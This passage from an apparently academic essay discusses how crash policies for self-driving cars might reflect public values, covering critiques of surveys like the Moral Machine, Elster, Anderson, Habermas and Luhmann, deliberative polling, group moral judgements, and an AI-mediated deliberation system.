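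A German judge who consulted GPT-4 about a case of this kind could have received advice that conflicted with the constitution, even after telling the model which principle to apply. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, which may follow such instructions better.

### Scoring a model against the crowd

LaCroix thinks that tests of this kind misuse the dilemmas. A machine learning benchmark consists of a dataset and a measure of how well a model performs on it. In image recognition, the dataset includes labels that give the right answers. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no such benchmark is possible for ethics. Their earlier draft cites evidence that about 3.3% of the labels in some widely used datasets are wrong, but people can find and correct these errors by looking at the pictures. For a crash dilemma, the "right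 answer" is just what most respondents chose, with no independent way to check whether it is right.

According to LaCroix, the mistake comes from forgetting what thought experiments like Foot's and Thomson's are for. LaCroix describes the result of comparing such cases as a conditional, in which a certain explanation holds if people have certain intuitions. This doesn't show that the intuitions are correct, so using them to validate a machine is a category mistake. LaCroix also says that a moral dilemma is designed to have no right answer.

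This last claim is too strong. Foot was sure that the judge may not frame an innocent man, and she used that verdict as a fixed point for testing principles. Some of the website's questions are hardly dilemmas. A model that would kill a child to save a cat gives the wrong answer by the standards of the German commission, the public and nearly every moral theory. But developers could write down the answers to such questions without a survey. LaCroix's argument holds for the contested questions, which include those about age.

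A moral anti-realist could reply that if there are no objective moral facts, agreement with people may be the closest thing to ethical behaviour that anybody can measure. LaCroix accepts this but calls it beside the point, because researchers who measure agreement often believe, and tell others, that they have measured ethics. Companies do much of the research, and a manufacturer could use a high score to advertise its car as ethical.

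A test that measures a model's distance from the human averages penalises it for obeying rule 9. A model that ignores age, gender and status, as the rule requires, has an age effect of 0, but the "correct" value on this test is 0.49. A model that copies the website's visitors in everything, including their preference for executives over homeless people, gets a perfect score.

A better way to defend such tests is to change what their scores are used for. Human answers are the right standard for a benchmark such as *SimBench*, which measures how well a model simulates them. Engel and colleagues call their human data "ground truth" but don't conclude that a model should match it. They use the comparison to detect that a model has picked up norms nobody chose for it, and then ask whether it can follow the norms of a legitimate lawmaker, which may differ from popular opinion.

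LaCroix could accept that use, because he objects to proxies only when researchers lose sight of what the proxies measure. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics, so that they have to say whose values a model should reflect. A German developer who tested a model against rule 9 would then look for an age effect of 0, and would treat a score of 0.49 as a fault even though it exactly matches that of the visitors to the Moral Machine.

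## Whether values are individual judgements at all

Asking whose values a machine should reflect assumes that values belong to somebody. Premise 5 of the survey argument rests on the same assumption. It holds that individuals have their values before any exchange with others, and that researchers can capture these values by measuring them and adding them up. Several philosophers and sociologists think this view is mistaken about what values are. If they are right, a survey could measure the wrong thing even with ideal questions and an ideal voting rule.

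### Three claims in one premise

The premise runs together three claims:

1. Values exist only in individual minds.
2. People's values are settled before they discuss the question.
3. Each person's answer deserves equal weight, just as the person gave it.

These claims are independent. Suppose Ruth thinks a car should protect its passenger, then changes her mind after talking to a neighbour whose daughter was hit on a crossing. Her view wasn't settled before the conversation, but it was in her own head before and after. A pollster can accept this and still treat values as individual judgements by asking Ruth after the conversation instead of before it, and counting her answer as one person's.

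People can also reject equal weights and keep the other claims. The participants in the Pittsburgh food study gave some groups more votes than others without taking a position on what values are. Conversely, someone who thinks fairness exists only in the practices of a community can still want every member to have one vote.

The claim that values are settled in advance is the easiest to give up, and some AI researchers already have. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) criticises alignment research that treats values as static, for example by reducing privacy to a set of predefined preferences. As people become more aware of environmental damage, a system may have to give sustainability more weight. But the paper still starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of universal values, which researchers usually test by giving individuals questionnaires. *Multi-level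 Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) moves further from the individual. It describes values as something people constantly reinterpret through practice and interaction, and sorts them into universal, national or industry, and organisational levels, with no level for individual values.

### What people buy and what they vote for

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the social theorist Jon Elster objects to treating politics as a kind of shopping. In social choice theory, the decisive political act is a secret vote, and the aim is the best compromise between fixed private interests. Shoppers don't have to explain why they prefer apples to pears, but voters decide what happens to other people, so Elster thinks they should have to defend their choices in public. In a passage that the political theorist John Schwarzmantel quotes, he says politics must be "an open and public activity".

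Elster objects to adding up preferences as they stand for three reasons. People may misreport what they want to get their way. Their preferences may not be their own, as when someone who has never known a safe street stops wanting one. And an efficient compromise can still be unjust. Public argument might help, because a speaker can hardly defend a policy to others by saying it suits him. If he keeps having to talk about the common good, he may come to care about it.

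In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the American philosopher Mark Sagoff described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few said they would visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. But when he asked whether the government was right to let Disney build it, nearly all of them said no. Sagoff argued that an economist can't weigh this objection against the students' wish to visit the resort by asking how much they would pay. The objection is a judgement about what the country should do, so assessing it means examining the reasons for it.

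Research on cars found a similar split. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, distinguished the algorithms people would accept "as citizens" from those they would accept "as car owners". They ran six online surveys of Americans in 2015, with between 182 and 451 participants in each. These are the median answers to some of their questions:

| Question | Median answer |
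|---|---|
| What is the most moral way to program a car, from protecting the passenger at all costs (0) to minimising deaths (100)? | 85 |
| How likely would you be to buy a car that minimises deaths, if this meant sacrificing you and a relative? | 19 |
| How likely would you be to buy a car that protects you both, even if it kills 10 or 20 pedestrians? | 50 |
| How likely would you be to buy a car if the government required it to minimise deaths? | 21 |
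| How likely would you be to buy a car without such a requirement? | 59 |

In another of the surveys, participants divided 100 points between several algorithms. A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

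These results fit Sagoff's distinction, but a simpler explanation also fits them. Suppose that once a year, in a town of 11,000 people, a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Each person's yearly risk of dying this way is 10 in 11,000 if all cars protect their passengers and 1 in 11,000 if all cars sacrifice them. But whatever the others drive, Ruth lowers her own risk by buying a car that protects her. She can therefore want a protective car for herself and sacrificing cars for everyone else without having separate preferences as a citizen and as a consumer. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to free-ride.

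The usual solution to a social dilemma is a law that binds everyone, but participants disliked that idea. Even when the sacrifice would save ten lives, their average support for enforcing it was only about 40 out of 100. Whether to pass a law is clearly a question for citizens, so if Sagoff's distinction explained everything, people who judged the sacrifice moral should have supported the law. Perhaps they were still thinking as car owners, or perhaps they thought that an act can be right even if the state should not enforce it.

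The study shows that Ruth has no single answer for a survey to collect, but it doesn't show that values exist outside people's heads. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that their figures describe opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and may change as people discuss it.

Engineers may not always have reason to prefer the citizen's answer. The economist Michael Munger argues in *Citizen or Consumer?* that voters are self-interested too, and that they often know and care less than consumers about getting things right. A buyer who chooses a bad car has to drive it, whereas a single vote almost never changes the outcome. *Unveiling the vote* examines whether largely self-interested people could live up to an ideal of voting, in secret or in the open. It assumes that they want social acceptance as well as money. If so, open voting gives them a reason to choose what they can defend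 to others. A visitor who answered the Moral Machine alone had no such reason, but also had no need to fear the neighbours' disapproval.

### Valuing as a shared practice

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asks whether anybody could value things alone. People value things in different ways, such as loving their children, respecting strangers, admiring paintings and using tools. Each way comes with norms about how to feel and act, which people learn from one another. According to Anderson, a person can honour a guest only where others recognise certain words and gestures as honouring.

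Driving has such norms. In many places, drivers slow down near playgrounds and wait behind school buses. Doing this shows care for children, partly because everybody understands it that way. If Anderson is right, the preference vectors fitted to the Moral Machine's data leave something out, because they rank a child and a pensioner on a single scale, while the respect that drivers owe a pensioner differs in kind from the care they owe a child.

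A defender of the individual picture can accept most of this. Nobody can want to castle in chess unless other people have kept up the game, but the wish to castle is still one player's wish, and we can ask her about it. Anderson's argument shows that individuals need shared practices to value things, but not that the practices do the valuing. The argument is a stronger objection to taking people's answers at face value. A click to save the child could express care for children or a low opinion of the old, and only someone who knows the respondent's reasons and the norms behind them can tell which.

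### What everyone affected could accept

A shared practice can also be a bad one, so people need a way to criticise the norms they have inherited. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a test in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983). It has two principles, which he calls D and U:

- **D, the discourse principle:** a norm is valid only if everyone it affects approves of it, or could approve of it, as a participant in a practical discourse.
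- **U, the principle of universalisation:** for a norm to be valid, everyone affected must be able to accept the effects that following it generally would have on each person's interests, and must prefer these effects to those of the known alternatives.

A practical discourse is a discussion about what to do in which anyone may take part, question any claim and express any need, without being put under pressure. In a poll, respondents don't have to give reasons, and the majority wins even if the minority has a good objection. The Moral Machine also asked about single crashes, whereas the universalization principle (U) is about what happens when everybody follows a rule.

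The two programs from the statistical trolley problem show how hard the test is to pass. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Cyclists can object to B because A would spare 14 of them, and passengers can object to A for the same reason. If everyone speaks only from self-interest, neither program passes. Habermas expects participants to take up one another's point of view, and a passenger who did might grant that A is fairer because it greatly reduces deaths in both groups. It is hard to predict whether real passengers would agree, and Habermas insists that philosophers can't settle such questions for other people by thinking alone.

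Habermas therefore rejects the claim that people's views are settled before they talk, and he doesn't count answers exactly as people give them. But he gives the individual more power than a survey does, because one pensioner's well-founded objection is enough to show that a norm is invalid, while their vote would hardly affect an average of millions.

### Values that nobody states

Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist and long-standing opponent of Habermas, argued that values are not located in people's minds. He made the argument in a 1992 lecture, published in translation as *Are There Still Indispensable Norms in Our Society?* (Luhmann, 2008). The lecture began with a sacrificial dilemma in which a police officer has captured a terrorist leader and could probably save many lives by torturing him. Luhmann asked his audience, "Would you do it?" He suggested varying the number of lives from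 10 to 1,000, and then supposed that the terrorists had a nuclear bomb. He used the case to find out what values can and can't do, without counting answers or giving one himself.

In Luhmann's theory, society consists of communication, not of people or their thoughts. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) explains that he kept communication strictly apart from consciousness and regarded misunderstanding as normal rather than as a breakdown. Ruth and her neighbour can't see into each other's minds, so they have to take some things for granted to talk at all. Values provide that shared basis, according to Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021) in *Unlocking Luhmann*.

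People who talk about smoking, for instance, assume that everyone prefers health to disease. Nobody says so, because that would invite disagreement, and anyone who asked "Why health?" would seem to be provoking the others. In this sense, a value is something speakers rely on without stating, and they can do so even if some of them privately doubt it.

Luhmann argues that values don't settle conflicts between values. Everyone prefers peace to war and freedom to bondage, but no fixed ranking puts freedom above security in every case. People need to make a decision only when values conflict, which is when values stop guiding them. They then decide case by case, using whatever the situation offers. Baraldi and colleagues add that people can do almost anything in the name of freedom.

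This may explain why people surveyed agree almost unanimously that cars should ignore gender, but give different answers about age depending on how the question is worded. On age, they have to choose between protecting children and treating people equally, and if Luhmann is right, they have no ranking of the two to report. However, their answers would also be unstable if they gave the two values fixed but nearly equal weights, so we can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

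If speakers only assume that others share a value, as Luhmann argues, they can be wrong, and this weakness in his account matters to anyone writing a rule for cars. Half the people in a room might doubt that children should come first, but each keeps quiet because everybody else seems sure. A secret survey can reveal these doubts when a public discussion might not. Luhmann also meant to describe society, not to advise it, and he told the lawyers in his audience not to expect a recommendation.

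Luhmann was no more hopeful about Habermas's approach. Habermas relies on uncoerced discussion to produce uncoerced understanding, which in Luhmann's view assumes what it is supposed to produce. Luhmann also complained that Habermas ignored cases like the captured terrorist, where the question is whether anybody may break a valid law.

### Procedures in place of values

If values such as fairness are too vague to settle conflicts, perhaps designers should stop trying to build them into machines, as Belliger and Krieger (2023) argue in *New Perspectives on AI Alignment*. They agree with Luhmann that democratic societies justify decisions by the procedure used to reach them, not by a shared morality, but they reject his picture of society as a set of systems with boundaries. In their view, an AI is a network of software, companies, users, regulators and everyone else involved. It cannot be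 understood by looking at the software alone, just as traffic jams cannot be explained by looking at the automobile alone.

Their model is constitutional AI, a method in which the company Anthropic trains a language model to follow written principles. They would keep the constitution but fill it with rules about procedure. They propose five, and the last column of this table suggests what each might mean for cars:

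| Procedural value | What it requires | Possible meaning for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Taking account of | Look for everyone and everything that the network could affect | Find out how a crash policy changes the risks to cyclists and wheelchair users |
| Producing stakeholders | Enable those affected to influence the network | Give them a say in the policy |
| Prioritising, instituting, excluding | Negotiate who does what, and let the results become routine | Agree on who sets the maximum acceptable risk |
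| Localising and globalising | Deal with local conditions without ignoring wider effects | Adapt to a town's streets and track the effects elsewhere |
| Separating powers | Prevent any part from dominating | Stop manufacturers from judging their own crashes |

This view of alignment is communicative because it defines a good outcome as whatever results from a well-run exchange between the people and things involved. The rules also apply to themselves, so participants can revise the constitution as they go.

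Belliger and Krieger admit that their principles are very abstract and that designers would have to specify them for each use, such as an automated transport network. A harder problem is that the principles contain substantive values. A cyclist should have a say because her life matters as much as a passenger's, which is a claim about equality, not procedure. Belliger and Krieger hope to find the right principles by studying how networks work best, but a smuggling ring can also be a well-run network. They need a standard for "best" that studying networks can't provide, for the same reason that survey results can't establish an "ought".

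Bombaerts (2026), in *From Morality Installation in LLMs to LLMs in Morality-as-a-System*, uses Luhmann more cautiously. Bombaerts argues that a language model's moral behaviour comes from seven interacting parts, among them the training data, the instructions a company adds, the moderation and the user interface, and that it can drift after release. Researchers have found, for example, that further training on as few as ten examples can weaken a model's safeguards. Developers tend to think instead that they install morality during training. Bombaerts doesn't want to abandon training on human feedback, and acknowledges that the framework doesn't settle which values to encode. A company that adopted it would monitor its models better but would still need to decide what to monitor them for.

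### One choice, repeated by a whole fleet

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques raises another objection to the individual picture, one that doesn't depend on any theory of society. Jaques writes in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Someone who imagines herself at the wheel chooses one action, while an engineer chooses a rule for every car. Jaques therefore thinks we should ask what kind of world the rule would create.

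If the policy is for cars to swerve onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, the road becomes the safest place to walk. If cars protect only pedestrians who cross legally, the policy in effect makes death the penalty for jaywalking. Thinking about policies also raises options that a picture of a crash leaves out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines. For the cases that remain, Jaques suspects that the fairest rule would leave the result to chance.

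Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, explains how a fleet can discriminate even if each individual decision seems defensible. Human drivers react differently from one another, so their choices partly cancel out. Cars with the same code react alike, and cars that learn on their own may converge on the same behaviour if they have similar goals.

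If human drivers faced 1,000 choices a year between a younger and an older group, and decided as visitors to the Moral Machine website did, they would spare the younger group about 745 times and the older group about 255 times. A fleet that followed the majority's preference as a fixed rule would spare the younger group all 1,000 times. The rule would discard the quarter of answers that favoured the older group, and could produce this outcome even if nobody wanted it.

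The law may not help the losers because, as Liu points out, courts often require proof of intent to discriminate, and a manufacturer can say that each decision only minimised harm. To show where such reasoning could lead, Liu imagines a device that makes its bearer immune to collisions with self-driving cars. A society might first give it to a few people it considers irreplaceable. Others would then want one, manufacturers would introduce ranks, and the pedestrian with the lowest rank would always be the one hit.

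Liu also objects to who is making the choice. The bystander at Thomson's switch has nothing to gain, but a passenger wants to survive and a manufacturer wants to sell cars. Liu proposes also collecting the views of pedestrians and others at risk, which is like asking the workers on the trolley tracks. Liu criticises single-crash thinking as strongly as Jaques does, but still wants to aggregate individual opinions.

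That is consistent, because most of what Jaques and Liu say counts against asking about single crashes, not against asking individuals. A survey could describe a rule and its effects over ten years, then ask people what they think of it. But Jaques also uses an argument from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that does count against treating values as individual judgements. People's preferences depend on what others prefer, so nobody can explain a social pattern by adding up individuals as though they were independent. For example, how much Ruth wants a protective car may depend on how many of her neighbours have one, and their preferences may depend on hers. A survey that asks each of them separately can't show what they would end up wanting.

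### The case for counting individuals anyway

Defenders of surveys can reply that people's answers already reflect a great deal of social exchange. Visitors to the Moral Machine had grown up with parents, laws and arguments about fairness, and the differences between countries suggest that they had learned some of their answers from the people around them. This is a good reply to the objection that surveys treat people as isolated individuals. It is less convincing for new questions, such as how a car should rank a child and a pensioner, because people had rarely discussed them.

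Communities can also be wrong, and they can be cruel to members who say so. Shared norms of honour have supported duels and caste systems, and the people who rejected those norms had to trust their own judgement over their community's. Elster prefers the forum to the market, but he notes that discussion can make people more selfish or irrational, and that a unanimous result may come from conformity. He would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it, and a secret ballot protects that minority.

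A community cannot speak for itself. Somebody has to say what "we" value, and it is often the person with the most power. Habermas avoids this danger by requiring the agreement of each person affected, and Belliger and Krieger try to avoid it by separating powers. Both proposals depend on individuals who can say no. So even if values do not exist only in individual minds, there is still good reason to ask individuals what they think.

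Finally, engineers have to finish the software. Elster accepts that time for discussion is limited and that if people still disagree when it runs out, they will have to vote. Arrow's theorem will apply to that vote too, though the participants will at least have heard one another's reasons. A deadline justifies counting the opinions people have at that point, but it justifies skipping the discussion and collecting first reactions only if there is no time to discuss. Engineers write crash policies months or years ahead, so they usually have time.

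### Priority for children

The survey evidence strongly supports sparing the child when a car must hit either a child or a pensioner. Paulo and colleagues' participants chose to spare the child more often than not, even when they could choose an impartial rule instead, and on the website even older visitors tended to spare the young. The older visitors' answers also matter for Habermas's test, because they are some evidence that pensioners could accept a rule that puts them at greater risk.

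Jaques answers that such a rule would drive old people out of public life. In his example, children could run about without fear in a supermarket car park full of self-driving cars, because the cars would swerve into the elderly to avoid them. This exaggerates the danger, since cars in a car park drive slowly and can usually stop. If the rule killed ten pensioners a year in a country with ten million, each would face an extra annual risk of one in a million, and few would stay at home because of it. The argument is much stronger for everyday driving. If every car kept slightly further from children and slightly closer to old people, each shift in risk would be tiny, but it would happen every day on every street.

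However small the numbers, a pensioner may also object to living under a rule that ranks her below others, even if she would forgive a driver who spared a child instead of her in an emergency. Liu grants that such a driver can give reasons that most people would accept, but a system that repeatedly puts the risk on elderly women would discriminate by age and sex.

Supporters of the rule can give a reason for it that people could not express by clicking. Everyone is young before they are old, so a permanent rule would treat people alike over a full lifetime, protecting them in childhood and withdrawing that protection if they reach old age. The same argument doesn't work for gender or race. But today's pensioners grew up before such cars existed, so they would go without the protection in old age, never having had it as children. They might accept this for their grandchildren's sake, or they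 might ask why the rule can't be introduced later.

Anderson's account suggests another way to protect children, which is to lower speeds near schools. This expresses care for children without treating anybody else as expendable, and it makes the streets safer for pensioners too, though drivers arrive a little later. The Moral Machine couldn't record support for lower speeds, because it showed visitors a car that was already out of control.

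Researchers could add lower speeds as a survey option and ask about policies instead of crashes, but they would still be recording what people think of each policy before hearing from those who would live with it. An 80-year-old who chose to spare a child in one picture might feel differently about a rule that every car will follow whenever she crosses the road, or she might agree to it after hearing a young parent's reasons.

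## Deciding through discussion

Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons and may change their minds before they decide. Its supporters hope that people will reach better answers than they started with.

Suppose a town asks Dora, Emil and Farah, whose rankings formed a circle, to draft a crash policy together. Going straight kills a child who is crossing against the light, going left kills two pensioners on the pavement, and going right kills the car's three passengers. A survey would only record their rankings. In a discussion, an engineer could correct them on the facts, and Farah would have to explain why she would sacrifice the passengers first. As Elster hoped, a fourth member who wanted to spare executives might drop the idea once he had to defend it in public. Somebody would probably ask why the car was going so fast, which would add an option to the original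 three. The group might also discover that they had been answering different questions, Dora about numbers and Farah about blame.

### How talking can break a circle

Suppose the engineer tells them that the passengers have seat belts and airbags, so each has an even chance of surviving a crash into the wall. Dora wants as few deaths as possible, and had ranked the wall last because it would kill all three passengers. It would now kill one and a half people on average, so she ranks it second, after the path that kills one child and before the path that kills two pensioners. Emil still ranks the paths by age, and Farah still ranks them by who caused the danger.

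| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Straight on | Right | Left |
| Emil | Left | Right | Straight on |
| Farah | Right | Straight on | Left |

They still have three different favourites, but going right now beats each of the other paths by two votes to one.

Nobody ranks turning right last any more, so the paths can be placed in a line (straight on, right, left), like the distances a car might leave between itself and a cyclist. Each person likes a path less the further it is from their favourite. Such rankings are called single-peaked. The favourite of the person in the middle, here Farah, beats every other path in a majority vote, so the majorities no longer form a circle.

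Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that discussion tends to produce rankings of this kind. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, used the idea to reconcile social choice theory with deliberative democracy, which people generally thought were at odds. Discussion may make the troublesome combinations of rankings rarer, though it can't refute Arrow's theorem.

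Discussion could lead people to see a choice in the same terms without any decisive new fact. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of people discussing electricity. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They start to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, put the three sources in the same order on that scale, and each pick a favourite point on it. List and colleagues call this meta-agreement, because people agree on what the question is but disagree about the answer.

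Some critics think meta-agreement is so demanding that it leaves little room for pluralism. They have a point. If a group decides that crash policy is a trade-off between safety and delay, someone who thinks the real issue is whether cyclists ever consented to the risk can't express her view on that scale. Her reason is therefore excluded before the group votes.

### What happened in deliberative polls

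In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same questions again. List and colleagues used nine of these polls, with between 132 and 343 participants each, covering 13 issues on which people had ranked three or more options. For each issue they calculated the largest share of people whose rankings fitted a single line. (For Dora, Emil and Farah, before the engineer spoke, it was two-thirds.)

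The share rose by 10 percentage points on average. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven should share their property-tax revenue. The options for that question ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they already suggested a scale.

The gains depended on how much attention the issue had already received and on how much people knew by the end:

| Earlier public attention | Everyone | Those who knew more at the end | Those who knew less at the end |
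|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +14 points | +21 | +13 |
| Moderate | +12 | +13 | +10 |
| High | −1 | +8 | −11 |

The last two columns leave out three electricity polls that had too few factual questions. The pattern suggests that people were learning and not just copying politicians they liked, though those who knew more at the end may also have differed in other ways. An experiment inside the New Haven poll is better evidence. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first. In each half, rankings on taxes moved into line largely or entirely around the time that half discussed taxes.

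On average, people's first choices became slightly more scattered after the weekend. But on eight of the 13 issues, the option that could beat every other by majority vote changed. In one Texas poll about electricity, the number of people who put new wind or solar plants first fell from 103 to 65, while the number who put conservation first rose from 25 to 115. A company that had relied on the earlier answers would have measured opinion accurately but, by its customers' later judgement, built the wrong thing. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that people's views are settled before they talk.

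It is less clear that discussion would help with crashes. Few people have thought much about crash policy, which is a reason to discuss it. But three sets of victims can't be placed on a scale as readily as the tax options could.

Group discussion also has well-known faults. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, set out the charges that it makes members' views more alike, pushes a group towards the nearer extreme, or lets some people dominate. Deliberative polls use trained moderators to make sure everyone speaks and all sides are heard. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation under these conditions. He directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and has worked on these polls for decades, so he isn't a neutral judge. Research on citizens' assemblies more generally has found both increases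 and decreases in polarisation.

A deliberative poll usually ends with a questionnaire rather than a vote because, as Democracy Journal observes of one such event, no authority is waiting for the participants' decision. If one were, somebody would have to count votes, and the choice of voting rule would matter again. Miller suggests that a deliberating group may be able to choose different rules for different kinds of issue. That seems sensible, provided the group picks the rule before knowing who would win under each one.

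### Groups and moral dilemmas

Experiments with electric shocks may be a poor guide to decisions about who should die. Psychologists have also done little research on how groups make moral decisions. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis cites a review of moral psychology in which only about 1% of studies dealt with the morality of groups.

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) asked people to judge acts that break a moral rule for the greater good. In one case, a journalist discovers that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, and keeps quiet because the story would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Participants judged each case privately, then in groups of four or five that had to agree on an answer, then privately again.

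Groups accepted these acts more readily than their members had on their own. But when the members judged alone again, their answers were much the same as before the discussion, so they may not have held the verdicts they went along with. The same shift appeared in a second experiment, held online, where people were also less anxious during and after the discussion. The researchers think that sharing the decision probably makes breaking a rule less distressing. If they are right, a group may approve of the journalist's silence without anyone having found a better argument for it.

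Another explanation is that groups pay more attention to outcomes. Someone who would push the heavy man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five lives, care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer doing something to doing nothing. The usual dilemmas can't separate these motives, because the act always breaks the rule and saves more people. In *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025), Marta Rokosz and colleagues separated them with a statistical model that relies on dilemmas with other combinations too, such as acts that break a rule and make things worse. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but they cared just as much about moral rules and were no keener to act.

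This seems more like an effect of reasoning than of relief. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. If discussion only made people think harder, groups should have shifted the same way. This argument is far from conclusive, because many older experiments found that reflection makes individuals more utilitarian.

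The shift may not be robust. Among the 221 participants in *Me versus we in moral dilemmas*, by Petru Curşeu and colleagues, groups were more utilitarian than their average member, though less so than their most utilitarian one. But Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies that found evidence against the shift. Participants rated whether each option in ten dilemmas was acceptable and whether it was required. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required.

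Someone who thinks the bystander must turn the trolley and someone who thinks he must not can compromise by agreeing that he may do either. That answer would give an engineer little help, because the car has to do one thing or the other. The groups also moved towards whatever most of their members already thought, and this time the members' private judgements changed too.

The makeup of the group also matters. Joaquín Navajas and colleagues (2019) had people in large live audiences judge moral scenarios and then look for a common answer in groups of three. The groups that found one often included somebody who was confident in a moderate view, along with people who held more extreme views less confidently. When the task is to divide something up, groups may not favour the greatest total. Ayumi Ueshima and colleagues (2021) found that a short discussion led people to allocate resources in a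 way that helped whoever had least. Dividing risk between Ruth, a cyclist and an oncoming driver is closer to that task than to a trolley case.

### Better reasoning or social pressure

Experiments with language models show that discussion can change verdicts without any outside information. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable an act was, either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

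All six models became more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of many, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Their responses did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. The patterns behind the shift varied by model. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so did the most good, while QwQ focused more on outcomes generally.

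The members of each group were copies of a model with the same training, so none had experience to share that the others lacked, yet their verdicts still changed. A shift alone is therefore poor evidence that a group has learned something. The result doesn't show that human groups change their verdicts for no good reason, since copies of a model can still produce different arguments and people are not language models.

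Better evidence would be that people keep their new view in private and can give a reason for it that they lacked before. Germar's participants kept their new view in private, but those in the 2022 experiments did not. Neither result rules out pressure, because people can absorb a majority's opinion and keep it. PsyPost's *Shocking study shows how group pressure can be a very dangerous weapon* (2024) describes research in which people conformed to a group's view of moral dilemmas even over video. The deliberative polls provide better evidence, since participants' factual knowledge rose on every issue where researchers measured it. But they tested knowledge of energy and constitutions, and there is no established correct answer to whether a car should favour a child.

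### Citizens discuss driverless cars

The French organisation Missions Publiques held a national debate on driverless cars and then an international one, for which it trained more than 20 partner organisations. Nearly 700 people in Singapore, Europe and North America took part in June 2019, according to its *Citizens' debate on driverless vehicles*. The whole series of dialogues involved 945 people in 15 cities. Participants in every city were optimistic about driverless transport, but the more automated a vehicle was, the less they trusted it.

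Participants in the Lille debate raised concerns that had little in common with the Moral Machine. Wiatrak and Mathieu (2019) list four main results, three of them about the transport system. People wanted driverless vehicles to fit in with walking and cycling. They wanted everyone to have access to the same service, and suggested that shared vehicles could help people who have reduced mobility, have no licence or live in the countryside. They also wanted the metropolitan authority to lead the change.

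A picture of a crash could not have offered participants these options. But the organisers had asked about the future of mobility, so the results don't show that people think crash dilemmas are unimportant. An organiser who sets the agenda has some of the same power as a researcher who writes the questions. The French debate's partners included private companies as well as local authorities, so it is more important to know who chose the topics.

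Participants in Lille said that one day was not enough. Adding days costs more money, and fewer people can attend, so the discussion may be left to those with time and confidence. Organisers usually respond by keeping the panel small. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre held just seven focus groups and one world café (a discussion in which people move between tables) in three countries, according to *A participatory journey about Connected and Automated Vehicles promises*.

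A small panel can be a fair sample of the public, but its members stop being typical once they have spent a weekend with experts. This matters for the argument that engineers should consult the public so that people will accept self-driving cars. The millions who will buy these cars or encounter them as pedestrians haven't heard the reasons that moved the panel, so a quick poll might predict their anger better than the panel would. But the panel can give them reasons, and its members can explain what changed their minds.

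### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities tried to make deliberation cheaper by having an AI system mediate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who made the agreement of everyone affected the test of a norm. In groups of about five, participants took some 15 minutes over each question:

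1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the strongest ones from these predictions.
4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms. The participants rank these, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

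Both models started from Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained them on data from earlier participants, aiming to produce statements that whole groups would endorse. They chose a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from distorting the result by splitting the vote, which addresses one of the problems that paraphrases cause in chatbot training.

In 75 groups, the machine's statements were compared with a human mediator's, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, though they had some training and could earn a bonus for each win. In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time, so the criticisms seem to have helped.

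People's own positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. That gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to one person switching sides in every five groups. In 60% of cases, participants said their view hadn't changed.

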